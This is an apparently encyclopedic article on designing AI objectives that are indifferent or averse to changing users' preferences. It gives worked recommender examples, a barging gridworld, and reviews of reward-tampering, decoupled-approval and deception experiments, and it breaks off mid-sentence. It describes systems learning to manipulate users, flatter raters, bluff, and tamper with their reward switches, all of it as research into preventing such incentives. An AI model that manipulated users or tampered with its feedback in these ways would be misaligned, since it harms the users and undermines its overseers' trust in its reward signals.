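# Indifference and aversion to influencing people's preferences in AI objectives

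## The difference between not rewarding influence and penalizing it

Indifference and aversion to influence are two ways to design the objective of an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose actions can change what people want. An indifferent objective neither rewards nor penalizes the system for changing people's preferences, while an averse objective penalizes each change. Researchers propose both to address the same problem, which is that a system rewarded for clicks or approval can sometimes score better by changing its users than by serving them as they are. The two objectives lead to different results when the best way to do a task also happens to change people's preferences.

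An objective is a rule for scoring what a system does, and reward is the score. A recommender system (the software that picks the next post or video on a social media site) might receive one point of reward for every click. A chatbot might receive reward in proportion to the scores human raters give its answers. Training repeatedly adjusts the system toward actions that bring more reward. A person's preferences are her tastes, opinions and wishes, which lead her to click on one post and skip another. Influence is any change in a person's preferences or beliefs that the system's actions cause, whether or not the change helps the system. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing. For example, a recommender has influenced someone if it shows her her first woodworking video and woodworking becomes her lifelong hobby as a result.

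### How changing people comes to pay

Whether a user clicks on a post depends on both the post and the user. A designer who rewards clicks presumably hopes that the system will find better posts, but the system gets the same reward if the posts stay the same and the user changes in a way that produces more clicks. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) note in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that a recommender can do well by making its users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to the tastes they already have. Carey (2024) suggests one way this could happen in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*: emotional users' clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir strong feelings can raise the click rate.

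Human approval has the same weakness. Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe a rater who gives good marks to a summary because it sounds credible, although it misses key points. The rater has to read the summary before judging it, so the summary's effect on the rater's mind influences the mark. This holds even for a single exchange, though the effect is stronger in longer interactions. They say it is unclear whether current systems actually manipulate anyone, but their argument is about which behavior would be rewarded, so it doesn't depend on whether any particular system has learned that behavior.

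A recommender can learn to influence people's preferences without having a plan or any notion of what a preference is. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) treat incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict what an agent will do without knowing how it works inside. An agent here is anything that picks actions to score well on an objective. They assume only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. If a recommender tries enough sequences of posts during training, and some bring in more clicks because they change people, training will favor those sequences.

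### The instrumental control incentive

The fault is called an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over a variable when it can raise its reward by changing that variable. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses the term for what Carey and colleagues had called a control incentive in 2020. The longer name distinguishes control that serves the agent's objective from control that happens as a side effect.

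Researchers look for such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram. One node stands for the agent's decision, another for its reward (called "utility" in the papers), and the rest for facts about the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An agent can have an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if a path leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

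Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, illustrate the test with a man deciding whether to water his lawn. The weather affects how green the grass gets, so he would control the weather if he could. But his sprinkler doesn't affect the weather, so he has no instrumental control incentive over it. He does have one over the grass. For an agent to have this incentive, it must be able to change the variable, and the variable must affect its reward. An older definition left out the first condition. Carey and colleagues objected that it implied a chess program had an incentive to control whether its opponent resigned immediately, even when the program couldn't cause the resignation.

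A recommender that earns reward from clicks meets both conditions. The posts it shows affect the user's opinions, and those opinions affect her clicks.

Behind the test stands a definition that compares two expected rewards. Take an agent that already acts optimally. Now imagine that some variable X has the value it would have had if the agent had made a different decision, d, while everything else in the world responds to the decision that the agent really made. If the expected reward under this mixture differs from the expected reward without it, and this is so for every optimal way of acting, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over X. In symbols:

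E[U with X set to X_d | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

Here U is the total reward and X_d is the value that X would take under decision d. Everitt and colleagues explain this more intuitively by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy makes any difference to the reward.

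The absence of a path proves that an agent in that diagram has no instrumental control incentive over the variable, whatever numbers one attaches to the arrows. The presence of a path shows only that the incentive is possible, since the effects along it might be zero in a given case. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

Whether a system appears to have an incentive also depends on how one draws the diagram. Carey gives an example, for which he thanks Paul Christiano, of a system that uses Q-learning, a method that learns to estimate the future reward from each action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If one draws the whole system as a single agent pursuing reward, the next state of the world lies on the path from action to reward, so the agent has an incentive to shape it. If one counts only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the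 next state is no longer on that path, because the estimate depends only on the present state and the action, and the diagram shows no incentive. The system affects the world in the same way however it is drawn, so I would treat a diagram that shows no incentive as evidence mainly about the model of the system, and only secondarily about the system itself.

### Three objectives

An ordinary objective pays the recommender for clicks, however they come about.

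An indifferent objective rewards the clicks that the user would have given if her preferences had not changed. Carey describes a version that counts the clicks she would give if she had viewed inert content, which would have left her preferences alone. The system can still raise its score by finding posts that this particular user likes, because the hypothetical clicks depend on the posts, but it can no longer do so by changing her preferences. Farquhar and colleagues call such objectives path-specific because they count only some of the causal routes from action to reward.

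An averse objective subtracts a charge for influence:

reward = clicks − λ × (distance between the user's opinions and a baseline)

The baseline is how her opinions would have developed without the system's influence. The penalty weight, λ, sets how many clicks are needed to offset a given amount of change.

Changing the ordinary objective to the indifferent one removes the diagram's arrow from the user's changed opinions to the reward and keeps the arrow from the posts to her opinions. The system can still affect her as much as before, but it is no longer rewarded for doing so.

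Penalizing influence restores the path from the user's opinions to the reward, this time through the penalty. As Carey points out, the graphical test therefore finds that the agent again has an instrumental control incentive over her opinions. The incentive is now to keep them near the baseline. The test thus flags the ordinary and averse objectives but not the indifferent one. It can't rank the three by how much people change under each, because it detects only whether a change in opinion affects the reward, not how much change occurs.

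Ward and colleagues write that "impact measures try not to influence, while path-specific objectives don't try to influence", where impact measures are penalties on influence. Farquhar and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent that does not intend to affect some part of the world from one that tries not to influence it, or tries to keep it constant.

### Cats and pandas

The following example, adapted from an online discussion of the indifferent redesign, illustrates the difference numerically. A system chooses a sequence of five posts and shows them to a user one at a time. The user leaves at the first post she does not click. She clicks each cat post with probability 0.5. She initially likes pandas less and clicks the first panda post with probability 0.4, but if she clicks it, her opinion of pandas improves and she clicks every later panda post.

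Five cat posts get 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ = 0.969 expected clicks, since the user reaches each post only by clicking all the earlier ones. Five panda posts get either no clicks or five, for an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. The ordinary objective therefore favors the panda posts, which get about twice as many expected clicks. They give 40% of users a new opinion, and most of the clicks come from that change.

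If the agent still shows panda posts but the user's opinion is what it would have been had she seen cats, she clicks each panda post with probability 0.4. The expected total reward is then 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ = 0.660. The drop from 2.0 to 0.660 is the part of the reward that depends on changing her opinion. Because this drop is not zero, the agent by definition has an instrumental control incentive over her opinion.

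The indifferent objective initially scores the panda sequence at 0.660 because it holds her opinion at its original value. Cats still score 0.969, so the system shows cats and nobody's view of pandas changes. The operator gives up about one real click per user, but the redesign works as its proponents hope.

Suppose the probability of a click on the first panda post is 0.55 instead of 0.4 and everything else stays the same. (This variation was added to the original example and comes from no published source.) With the user's opinion held fixed, five panda posts score 0.55 + 0.55² + 0.55³ + 0.55⁴ + 0.55⁵ = 1.161, which is more than the cat posts score. The system with the indifferent objective therefore shows pandas, and 55 percent of users change their opinion, although the objective doesn't reward that change. It shows pandas because of the clicks they would get if users' opinions stayed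 the same.

| Chance of a click on the first panda post | Score of five cat posts | Score of five panda posts, ordinary objective | Score of five panda posts, indifferent objective | Users who change their opinion under the indifferent objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.969 | 2.000 | 0.660 | none |
| 0.501 | 0.969 | 2.505 | 0.972 | 50.1% |
| 0.55 | 0.969 | 2.750 | 1.161 | 55% |

In the last two rows, the ordinary and indifferent objectives lead to the same posts and the same changes in people's preferences, so someone who saw only the posts could not tell which objective the system had.

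The middle row is worrying because, at 0.501, the panda sequence is better at the task by less than four thousandths of a click per user, yet the system changes the opinions of half the people it serves to get that gain. An indifferent objective favors whichever sequence does better at the task, however small the gain and however much the sequence influences people. If two sequences score the same and only one changes people, the objective gives no reason to choose the one that doesn't.

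Every figure in the table would be the same if the panda posts were replaced with posts that make people angrier at their neighbors, as long as the click probabilities didn't change. The example assumes that the system knows each probability and the user's original opinion exactly, whereas a real recommender would have to estimate them. Better estimates would not remove the difficulty, because the system in the example correctly maximizes the objective its designer wrote down.

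Proponents of indifferent objectives accept this. Farquhar and colleagues say that a policy with no instrumental control incentive over part of the world may still systematically affect that part as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Carey describes a recommender much like the one with the likelier panda posts, where the user might prefer to click on the persuasive videos even before her preferences have changed.

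He also defines an impact incentive to cover such cases. An agent has an impact incentive over a variable if every optimal way of acting moves that variable more than some threshold distance from where a baseline way of acting would have left it. In this example, the baseline can be five cat posts, and the distance can be 1 if the user's opinion changes and 0 if it doesn't. With the first panda post at 0.55, the best sequence under the indifferent objective produces an expected distance of 0.55. The agent therefore has an impact incentive over the user's opinion but no instrumental control incentive.

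The graphical test for an impact incentive is correspondingly easier to meet. The decision must have a path to both the variable and the reward, but the path to the reward doesn't have to pass through the variable. A recommender with an indifferent objective still meets this condition, because the posts it chooses affect both the user's opinions and her hypothetical clicks.

An averse objective would penalize the 55 percent, and a heavy enough penalty would reverse the choice of pandas. It would also penalize the woodworker's new hobby, because a measure of distance from a baseline doesn't account for whether the change made the person better off.

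## The case for indifference: cutting the path from influence to reward

To spare the woodworker's new hobby from a penalty, a designer would have to tell the system which changes in people's preferences are good. Farquhar and colleagues call this an "unenviable task", and they begin their case for indifference by choosing not to attempt it. They would rather leave a system with no reason to change people's preferences than give it a reason to encourage the right ones.

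### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues divide what a system's actions can affect into robust state and delicate state. Delicate state is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action can easily harm it. For a recommender, users' preferences are delicate, while the bandwidth that its videos use might be robust, since a designer can put a price on bandwidth.

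Farquhar and colleagues list five things that can make a state subtle. There may be no defensible ranking of its values, or it may be wrong to put a ranking into code, as with people's political views. There may be a ranking that nobody trusts the designers to describe correctly. A reward may be right but impossible to enforce. For example, if the state is the program that calculates the reward, an agent that has altered the program may no longer lose any reward for doing so. The law may forbid the reward. For instance, a trading system that deliberately moves an asset's price may be committing market manipulation. Finally, designers may leave a state out of the reward because of the system's role. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a society wanting its judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

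Leaving the delicate state out of the reward doesn't solve the problem. The cat-and-panda recommender got no direct reward for opinions, but it still had an incentive to change them.

Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Such a state may still be easy to harm on purpose. One of their examples is a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. Another is a website that makes a user type "Delete my_repo" before it erases her code. This prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder, who can type the same words. A secret password would guard against both. Indifference suits states that are protected against accidental harm but not against deliberate harm.

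If preferences are like the puzzle box, an agent with no reason to look for the right spots can do its task and affect people in many small ways without doing much harm. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others push them in different directions, but they don't test this.

### Why they don't penalize influence

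A designer who dislikes manipulation could reward the preferences she considers healthy. The system would then have a reason to produce those preferences by whatever means worked best, which might be manipulation. She could instead penalize any departure from the preferences people would otherwise have had, but as Ward and colleagues point out, the system might then try to stop a user from developing new interests. In both cases the system scores well by controlling people's preferences. A more capable system would presumably control them better, whereas an indifferent system can use extra capability only to get better at its task.

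Farquhar and colleagues use "intend" in a weaker sense than usual when they describe an agent that doesn't intend to affect the delicate state. On their account, an agent affects a state intentionally if it has an incentive over that state and influences it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intentions from incentives. It defines intention in terms of the reasons for which an agent chose its way of acting, so it isn't enough that control over a variable would increase reward. But its definition also requires the outcome to be instrumental in getting reward. If no path leads from a user's opinions to the reward, the agent can't intend to change them on either definition.

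A judge who ignores politics may hand down a ruling that changes an election, but she doesn't rule that way to change it, and she doesn't bend the law to avoid changing it. A judge averse to influencing elections would bend the law to avoid it, which is why someone might not want one.

### How a path-specific objective scores an action

To leave out the effects on reward that pass through the delicate state, a path-specific objective scores each action in four steps:

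1. Choose a default action, ā, such as showing a neutral post.
2. Predict how the delicate state, Z, would develop after the default action. Call this prediction Z_ā.
3. Simulate what the candidate action, a, would do to everything else, but use Z_ā in place of the delicate state that a would really bring about.
4. Add up the reward in this mixed simulation. The total is the score for a.

In symbols:

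score(a) = E[U with action a, later actions from π, and Z set to Z_ā]

Here U is the total reward and π is the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the agent currently expects to follow later. In the cat-and-panda example, this calculation gave the panda posts their score of 0.660, with cat posts as the default.

Farquhar and colleagues take the idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who defined the path-specific effect of a cause as the part of its effect that travels along chosen arrows in a causal diagram. An action's path-specific effect is strictly the score above minus the reward the default action would have brought. That reward is the same for every candidate action, so leaving it out doesn't change which action scores highest.

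The substitution removes the arrows in the diagram that lead to the delicate state from the agent's actions and from the robust state. The arrows from the robust state have to go because the agent can also influence the delicate state indirectly. For example, a recommender might keep someone online for an extra hour, and that hour might change her opinions. With both sets of arrows gone, no path runs from the action through her opinions to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over them. Its actions can still change her opinions in reality, because the substitution changes only the model that produces the score.

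Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to predict the delicate state.

| Baseline | What replaces the real delicate state | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The state that would follow if the agent used some trustworthy policy | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State | The state given by a rule for how it tends to develop | Knowledge of its natural course |
| Fixed value | The state as it is now, or as it was at the start | A measurement, and little expected change |

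They consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as approximations to it. If the designer instead inserts the state that the agent's own policy would produce, the result is the ordinary objective, which still includes the incentive to influence people's preferences. For the same reason, the substituted value must never depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated.

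Penalties and indifference both need a baseline, but I think they differ in what happens when the baseline is wrong. Suppose it wrongly predicts that a teenager's taste in music will stay the same. Under a penalty, the system loses reward whenever her taste changes, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Under a path-specific objective, the system picks songs to suit her old taste, which serves her badly, but it earns nothing extra if her taste stays the same.

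The score is also hard to estimate, because beyond a single step no experiment can measure it, even in principle. An experimenter would need to watch the same user stay online for the extra hour while her opinions developed as if she hadn't. A designer therefore needs a simulation or further assumptions about how people change. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the resulting estimates will sometimes be inaccurate, but argue that all three approximations still remove the incentive, because none lets the agent's action affect the substituted state. So errors in the baseline can make the system worse at its task without restoring the incentive to influence people.

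### The barging example

In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. If it takes the long path, the ice cream melts on the way and the agent gets a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it, so trying to walk that way achieves nothing. The agent can also barge the person into the river, which gives a reward of 0 and clears the short path. The person's position is the delicate state.

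A standard agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 0 + 10 = 10.

A path-specific objective with a fixed value scores the agent as if the person stays on the path, whatever the agent does. Barging and then taking the short path therefore scores 0, while the long path scores 1, so the agent takes the long path.

In a third version, the path-specific agent has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, and it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. The person's current position is then in the river, so the short path scores 10 and the agent deliberately takes it.

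To judge the results, Farquhar and colleagues also calculate an "oracle" return, which subtracts 11 for barging and represents what the designers really care about.

| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Average oracle return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Usually takes the long path, but takes the short path after an accidental barge | 1.43 | 0.9 |

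The two averages in the last row differ by 0.53. Each barge subtracts 11, so the difference amounts to roughly one accidental barge every twenty runs.

Farquhar and colleagues admit that in such a simple world a designer could penalize barging, but she would have to get the size of the penalty right. Barging and then taking the short path is worth 10 minus the penalty, while the long path is worth 1, so with any penalty below 9 the agent would still push the person into the river. The path-specific agent takes the long path without being told how bad it is to push someone into a river. This is the best argument for indifference in cases where nobody could say how large the penalty should be.

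The clumsy agent exploits an accident it had no reason to cause. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what we want. They argue that the person is in the river anyway, and that an agent that refused to use the short path would do worse even on the oracle return. I find the example less reassuring, because the agent also has no reason to walk carefully near the water. If the designers added an action that pulled the person out, the agent would get no reward for using it.

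### Earlier designs that use the same method

Farquhar and colleagues argue that several earlier proposals are path-specific objectives with different baselines.

*Agent Incentives* proposes training a separate model of a user's preferences, freezing it, and rewarding the recommender for the clicks that the model predicts. Changing the real user then brings no reward, because the model doesn't change with her. The paper adds that the model must predict what the original user would click, without absorbing the effect of posts she saw earlier. One way to achieve this would be to train the model on posts offered one at a time.

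The condition is easy to break. Take the version of the cat-and-panda example in which 40% of users click the first panda post and then click every later one. Of 100 users who start a panda sequence, 60 see one post and leave, and 40 see all five. They see 260 panda posts in total and click 200 of them. A model that learned from these records without regard to order would put the chance of a click on a panda post at 77%, when the original user's chance is 40%. The frozen model would then score five panda posts at about 2.44 clicks, against 0.969 for cats, and the recommender would go back to converting people. (This calculation is an illustration and comes from neither paper.)

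*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) concludes that a recommender whose user model is trained on past clicks can be influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though the usual diagram shows no incentive to do so. Those clicks reflect how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people reacted differently, the model's predictions would change, and so would the recommender's choices. The usual diagram does not show this because it is the same whether the model predicts the original user or the influenced one. Farquhar and Everitt co-wrote the paper, so the correction comes from within the research program. It is a serious one because training on past clicks is common and is the obvious way to build such a model.

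Even an accurate frozen model can keep a person's preferences from changing. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Bob, who is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences but would return to his natural views if the system left him alone. Because the system judges every future step by his initial preferences, it keeps showing him conspiracy content, and he never returns to those views. They call this "reward lock-in". The system gets no reward for Bob's opinions themselves, and his continued belief is a by-product of giving him what he used to want.

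Decoupled approval uses a policy baseline. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is, and that could learn to make her easier to satisfy. In the paper's design, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the user to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

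Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and flattery deserves 0, but flattery puts the user in such a good mood that she adds 10 to her next rating. If the system asks her to rate the action it has just taken, flattery gets 10 and work gets 1, so the system learns to flatter. Now suppose the system flatters 30% of the time but chooses which action to ask about independently of the one it took. Her good mood then adds an average of 3 to the rating of either action, so work averages 4 and flattery averages 3. Work stays ahead by 1 however often the system flatters, so training favors work.

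Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds on average if the distortion adds the same amount to every rating. They also tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world for studying tampering, where standard agents tampered with their feedback while the decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did the task well. The assumption matters for preferences because if flattery made the user fonder of flattery in particular, the distortion would no longer be equal across ratings and the proof wouldn't apply. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic kinds of distortion.

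Counterfactual reward functions also use a policy baseline. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate them with an agent that moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Two switches determine whether rocks and diamonds add to the agent's reward or subtract from it, and the agent can flip a switch by standing on it. The user wants diamonds, but the switches initially reward rocks, and visiting the user corrects them. An ordinary agent sets the switches to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything. A counterfactual agent uses the reward function that would be in force if it had followed a safe policy, in this case walking to the user and staying there. That function rewards diamonds, so the agent collects diamonds.

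The same paper describes agents that evaluate the future with their current reward function, which Farquhar and colleagues classify as another use of a fixed value. Such an agent may foresee that visiting the user would change its reward function and hence its later behavior. If it takes this into account when planning, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it ignores the effect, it collects diamonds as intended. So freezing the reward function used to evaluate outcomes isn't enough, because a change to the agent's reward function can still affect the reward through the agent's later actions.

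The general idea of ignoring one route to reward is several years older than the path-specific objective. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor (2016) formalized a suggestion by Chris Olah and noted that it resembles utility indifference, a proposal from shutdown research.

A more recent design, *MONA* (2025), trains an agent by rewarding each action for its immediate result plus a human or other overseer's estimate of how much it will help later. The agent gets no credit for what actually happens later, so it has no reason to learn a multi-step plan whose value the overseer can't see. A recommender trained this way wouldn't be rewarded for converting someone now to get panda clicks later, unless the overseer approved of the conversion. The agent still has an incentive to win over the overseer within a single step, and the paper presents this as trading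 one problem for an easier one.

### What an indifferent agent gives up

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested path-specific training in two small games. In the first, a player who is strong nine times out of ten chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent sees the choice and decides whether to attack. The player earns 2 points for escaping attack and 1 for matching its choice to its strength (defending if strong, retreating if weak). Always defending earns 2.9 on average and honest play earns 2.8, so a player maximizing its score will bluff when weak. The path-specific agent was trained as though its choice couldn't affect the opponent, so its choice could earn only the 1 point for matching its strength, and it learned to play honestly.

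In the second game, one player sees a number and sends a message to the other, who has to bet on the number. The first player earns reward only through the other's bet. When training ignored the bet's effect on reward, every message scored the same, so the path-specific agent learned nothing. An agent trained with a rival method, which checked policies for deception and rejected the deceptive ones, learned to report the number honestly. Sahbane and colleagues conclude that path-specific training rules out teaching and persuasion as well as deceit. They call their single-step games simplistic, but the result follows from the definition and would hold in a larger game. A recommender trained this way can still find posts that suit people as they are, but a tutor rewarded only for what its pupil came to believe would score the same whatever it taught.

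The designer also has to choose correctly which variables belong to the delicate state. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that a system's lack of incentive to influence one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. Suppose a designer protects users' opinions but rewards the system for the time users spend in discussion groups, and the group that holds people longest also radicalizes them. The system will steer people into that group, much as it would if it were trying to change their opinions.

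A path-specific policy can still change people systematically as a side effect, so removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues concede this and point out that the earlier designs rest on the same requirement without acknowledging it. Ward and colleagues add that path-specific objectives don't help with echo chambers, in which a system keeps serving people's existing views and so hardens them.

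It is much harder to show that a state is stable than to show that it is unstable, which takes only one bad case. Farquhar and colleagues call stability "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree". Their best candidates for stable states are reward programs that engineers can isolate from the rest of a system, and political preferences, which already withstand competing pressures. User preferences in their own simulated recommender are not stable, because users grow more interested in whatever they see, and even random recommendations change their tastes.

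## The case for a cost: penalties and limits on induced preference change

If even random recommendations change people's tastes, a designer can choose how a recommender changes its users but not whether it does. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) base their case for a penalty on this point in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They want designers to estimate how a recommender would shift users' preferences before deploying it, decide whether the shift is acceptable, and perhaps train the recommender to avoid it.

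### Why influence should have a price

Carroll and colleagues point out that a system scored on clicks could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still appear to perform well. They argue that the value of a preference shift "should not be zero", as it is in current systems.

An indifferent objective also gives zero weight to influence on users' preferences, but does so deliberately. In the cat-and-panda example, this let the system change the preferences of half its users for almost no gain in clicks. A penalty of one hundredth of a click for each user changed would have reversed that choice. The right penalty may be very hard to set, but when influence barely improves performance on the task, almost any penalty is better than none.

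In the 2022 proposal, the designer lists a few ways for preferences to develop that she trusts, called "safe shifts", and the system loses reward as users' preferences depart from them. She doesn't have to say which preferences are good, the task that Farquhar and colleagues declined. The list doesn't have to be complete either. Some harmless changes will be missing from it, and the system will lose reward for those too, which Carroll and colleagues accept as a consequence of being cautious.

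Some researchers would instead shorten the system's planning horizon, much as *MONA* does. The 2022 paper argues that a system unable to plan manipulation can still shift people in systematically undesirable ways. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on changing reward functions gives the example of clickbait, which earns a click now but reduces the user's trust in later recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead always shows the clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it because it would lose later clicks. The short-sighted system's influence is incidental, because it gains nothing from the user's disillusionment, but it still causes that disillusionment.

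### How the safe-shift penalty works

The method needs only the records that a platform already keeps, plus an assumption about how people choose.

1. Collect data on what users saw and what they picked.
2. Train a model to predict each next choice in two stages. It estimates the user's current preferences, and then an assumed rule turns those preferences and the items on offer into the probability of each choice. Nobody can observe the preferences, but the choices they imply can be checked against the data.
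3. Simulate a new recommender. It offers items, the model draws a choice, and both go into the history before the next round.
4. Estimate how the same user's preferences would have developed along a safe course.
5. Subtract the difference from the recommender's reward.

The fourth step is difficult because earlier recommenders have already influenced the people in the data. Carroll and colleagues therefore train one model to infer a user's original preferences from her later choices, and another to predict how those preferences would develop under a different recommender.

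They use two safe courses that a user's preferences could take. In the first, which they call a very crude proposal, her initial preferences never change. The second is meant to capture how her preferences would change naturally. Ideally, it would follow someone who could see all the available content and decide for herself, but no such person exists, so they substitute a user who receives random recommendations, since a random recommender at least isn't optimizing for anything.

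To compare two courses, take the items that the user picked under the new recommender. Let r_t(u) be the value of the item picked at step t to someone with preferences u. The difference is

D = Σ E[r_t(u_t) − r_t(u_t^safe)]

where u_t is what she actually prefers by step t and u_t^safe is what she would have preferred along the safe course. If she now values a video at 0.9 and would otherwise have valued it at 0.2, that step adds 0.7 to D. The recommender's full objective is

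Σ E[r_t(u_t)] − ν₁ D(initial) − ν₂ D(random)

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the penalty weights for the two safe courses.

Multiplying this out gives a surprising result. Each D contains the engagement term with a plus sign, so subtracting it lowers the weight on engagement and adds a reward for items that the safe-course user would have liked. If ν₁ and ν₂ add up to less than 1, dividing by what remains of the engagement weight gives the form that Carroll and colleagues use in training:

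Σ E[r_t(u_t) + ν₁′ r_t(initial) + ν₂′ r_t(random)]

They set all three terms to equal weight, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3.

The penalty therefore works as a bonus for serving the person the user was, or would have become. That makes it similar to a path-specific objective, and the 2024 paper groups the two methods together. But the objective still includes the engagement term, so the system keeps some incentive to change people, which the two bonuses have to outweigh. The influenced user also picks the item that is scored, so her changed tastes still affect the bonuses.

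D is also not a true distance, since it can be negative. If a change makes someone like her chosen items less than her earlier self would have, the system receives a bonus. Penalizing all change, regardless of direction, would require a different measure. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could replace theirs.

### The simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because no one can look up a real person's true preferences. Tastes and items are points on a circle, and a user gets the most value from items near her taste. Users' tastes start at around 130 degrees. Users choose most predictably when their tastes are near 270 degrees and somewhat predictably near 80, and predictable users bring more engagement. Their tastes drift toward the tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, a rule the researchers adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences.

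The researchers trained short-horizon and long-horizon recommenders, each with and without the penalty. In what they call oracle training, they trained the recommenders directly on the simulated users and evaluated them using the users' true preference dynamics, so errors in a learned model couldn't affect the results. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value to the user's initial self | Value to the user she would be under random recommendations | Sum |
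|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users' tastes far from where they started and into one region. The content it showed them had no value by their original tastes. The penalty kept users' tastes much closer to the safe courses and reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is about 30 percent. Compared with the unpenalized short-horizon recommender, engagement was only about 8 percent lower.

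The short-horizon recommender matters most for the dispute with indifference. Its reward at each step depends on preferences that are already settled, so it has no instrumental control incentive over later ones. It still pushed users in the same direction as the long-horizon system, though less strongly. Subtracting the fourth column from the second gives a rough measure of the influence, which was 3.70 for the short-horizon system and 8.58 for the long-horizon one. More than two-fifths of the effect therefore remained without that incentive. Adding the penalty to the long-horizon system reduced its figure to 0.71.

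The penalty had much less effect on the short-horizon system, whose figure fell only from 3.70 to 3.10. A system can't avoid a change that it doesn't foresee, and this one ignored how current items would affect later tastes. Aversion therefore requires a system that can predict how its actions change people, which is knowledge a manipulator also needs. An indifferent system doesn't need this knowledge, although its designer may still need it to calculate the baseline.

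The totals in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. They add up the three terms that the penalized systems were trained to maximize, so a score of 16.05 mostly shows that the training worked. The plots of users' tastes are better evidence. Tastes stayed closer to both safe courses under the penalized long-horizon system, though this is an improvement only if one accepts the safe courses as a standard. The researchers also built the environment so that a long-horizon system would gain from manipulation, and they warn that not every real setting works this way.

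The bonus for serving a past self appears in the table under the penalized long-horizon system, where D measured against initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. The recommender was offering items that users would have enjoyed more with their initial preferences than they did with their current ones, which hints at the common objection that penalties keep people's preferences from changing.

A real platform would have to both train and evaluate its recommender with the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues trained with the learned model but evaluated with the true dynamics, the penalized system reached a sum of 15.52, nearly as good as with oracle training, and the unpenalized one reached 3.36. Evaluating with the learned model instead gave the unpenalized system 7.17, more than double its true score. The two systems were still ranked correctly, so a company could use such a model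 to choose between recommenders, but using it to decide whether a single recommender is safe enough looks much riskier.

### Penalties that ignore preference change

A designer might hope to skip the model of changing preferences and simply penalize bad outcomes. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, prove that in one natural setting this achieves nothing. Their recommender never shows harmful items, but a user who rejects its suggestions may go and find something harmful elsewhere. The objective is

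P(click) − λ × P(harm)

If tastes are fixed, the chance of harm is (1 − P(click)) × h, where h is the chance that she picks something harmful when she chooses for herself. Substituting this into the objective gives (1 + λh) × P(click) − λh. The recommender can't affect h, so maximizing the objective means maximizing clicks, and even a very large λ leaves the feed unchanged.

The penalty matters only when tastes in the model drift toward whatever people pick, because h then depends on what the recommender showed earlier. Chee and colleagues used data from the MovieLens film-rating service to test policies that account for this drift, and labeled some films harmful based on IMDb's parental guidelines. Their policies did up to 77 percent better than the baselines at combining clicks with harm reduction. The researchers simulated the drift, as in the 2022 experiment.

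This kind of penalty would not apply to the woodworker, since it covers only harmful outcomes. But it requires a list of harmful items, and it rewards the system for steering people's tastes away from them. That may be acceptable for films unsuitable for children, but for political views someone would again have to say which preferences are good.

### Limits instead of penalties

A penalty lets the system buy influence. A constraint sets a limit that reward can't buy off:

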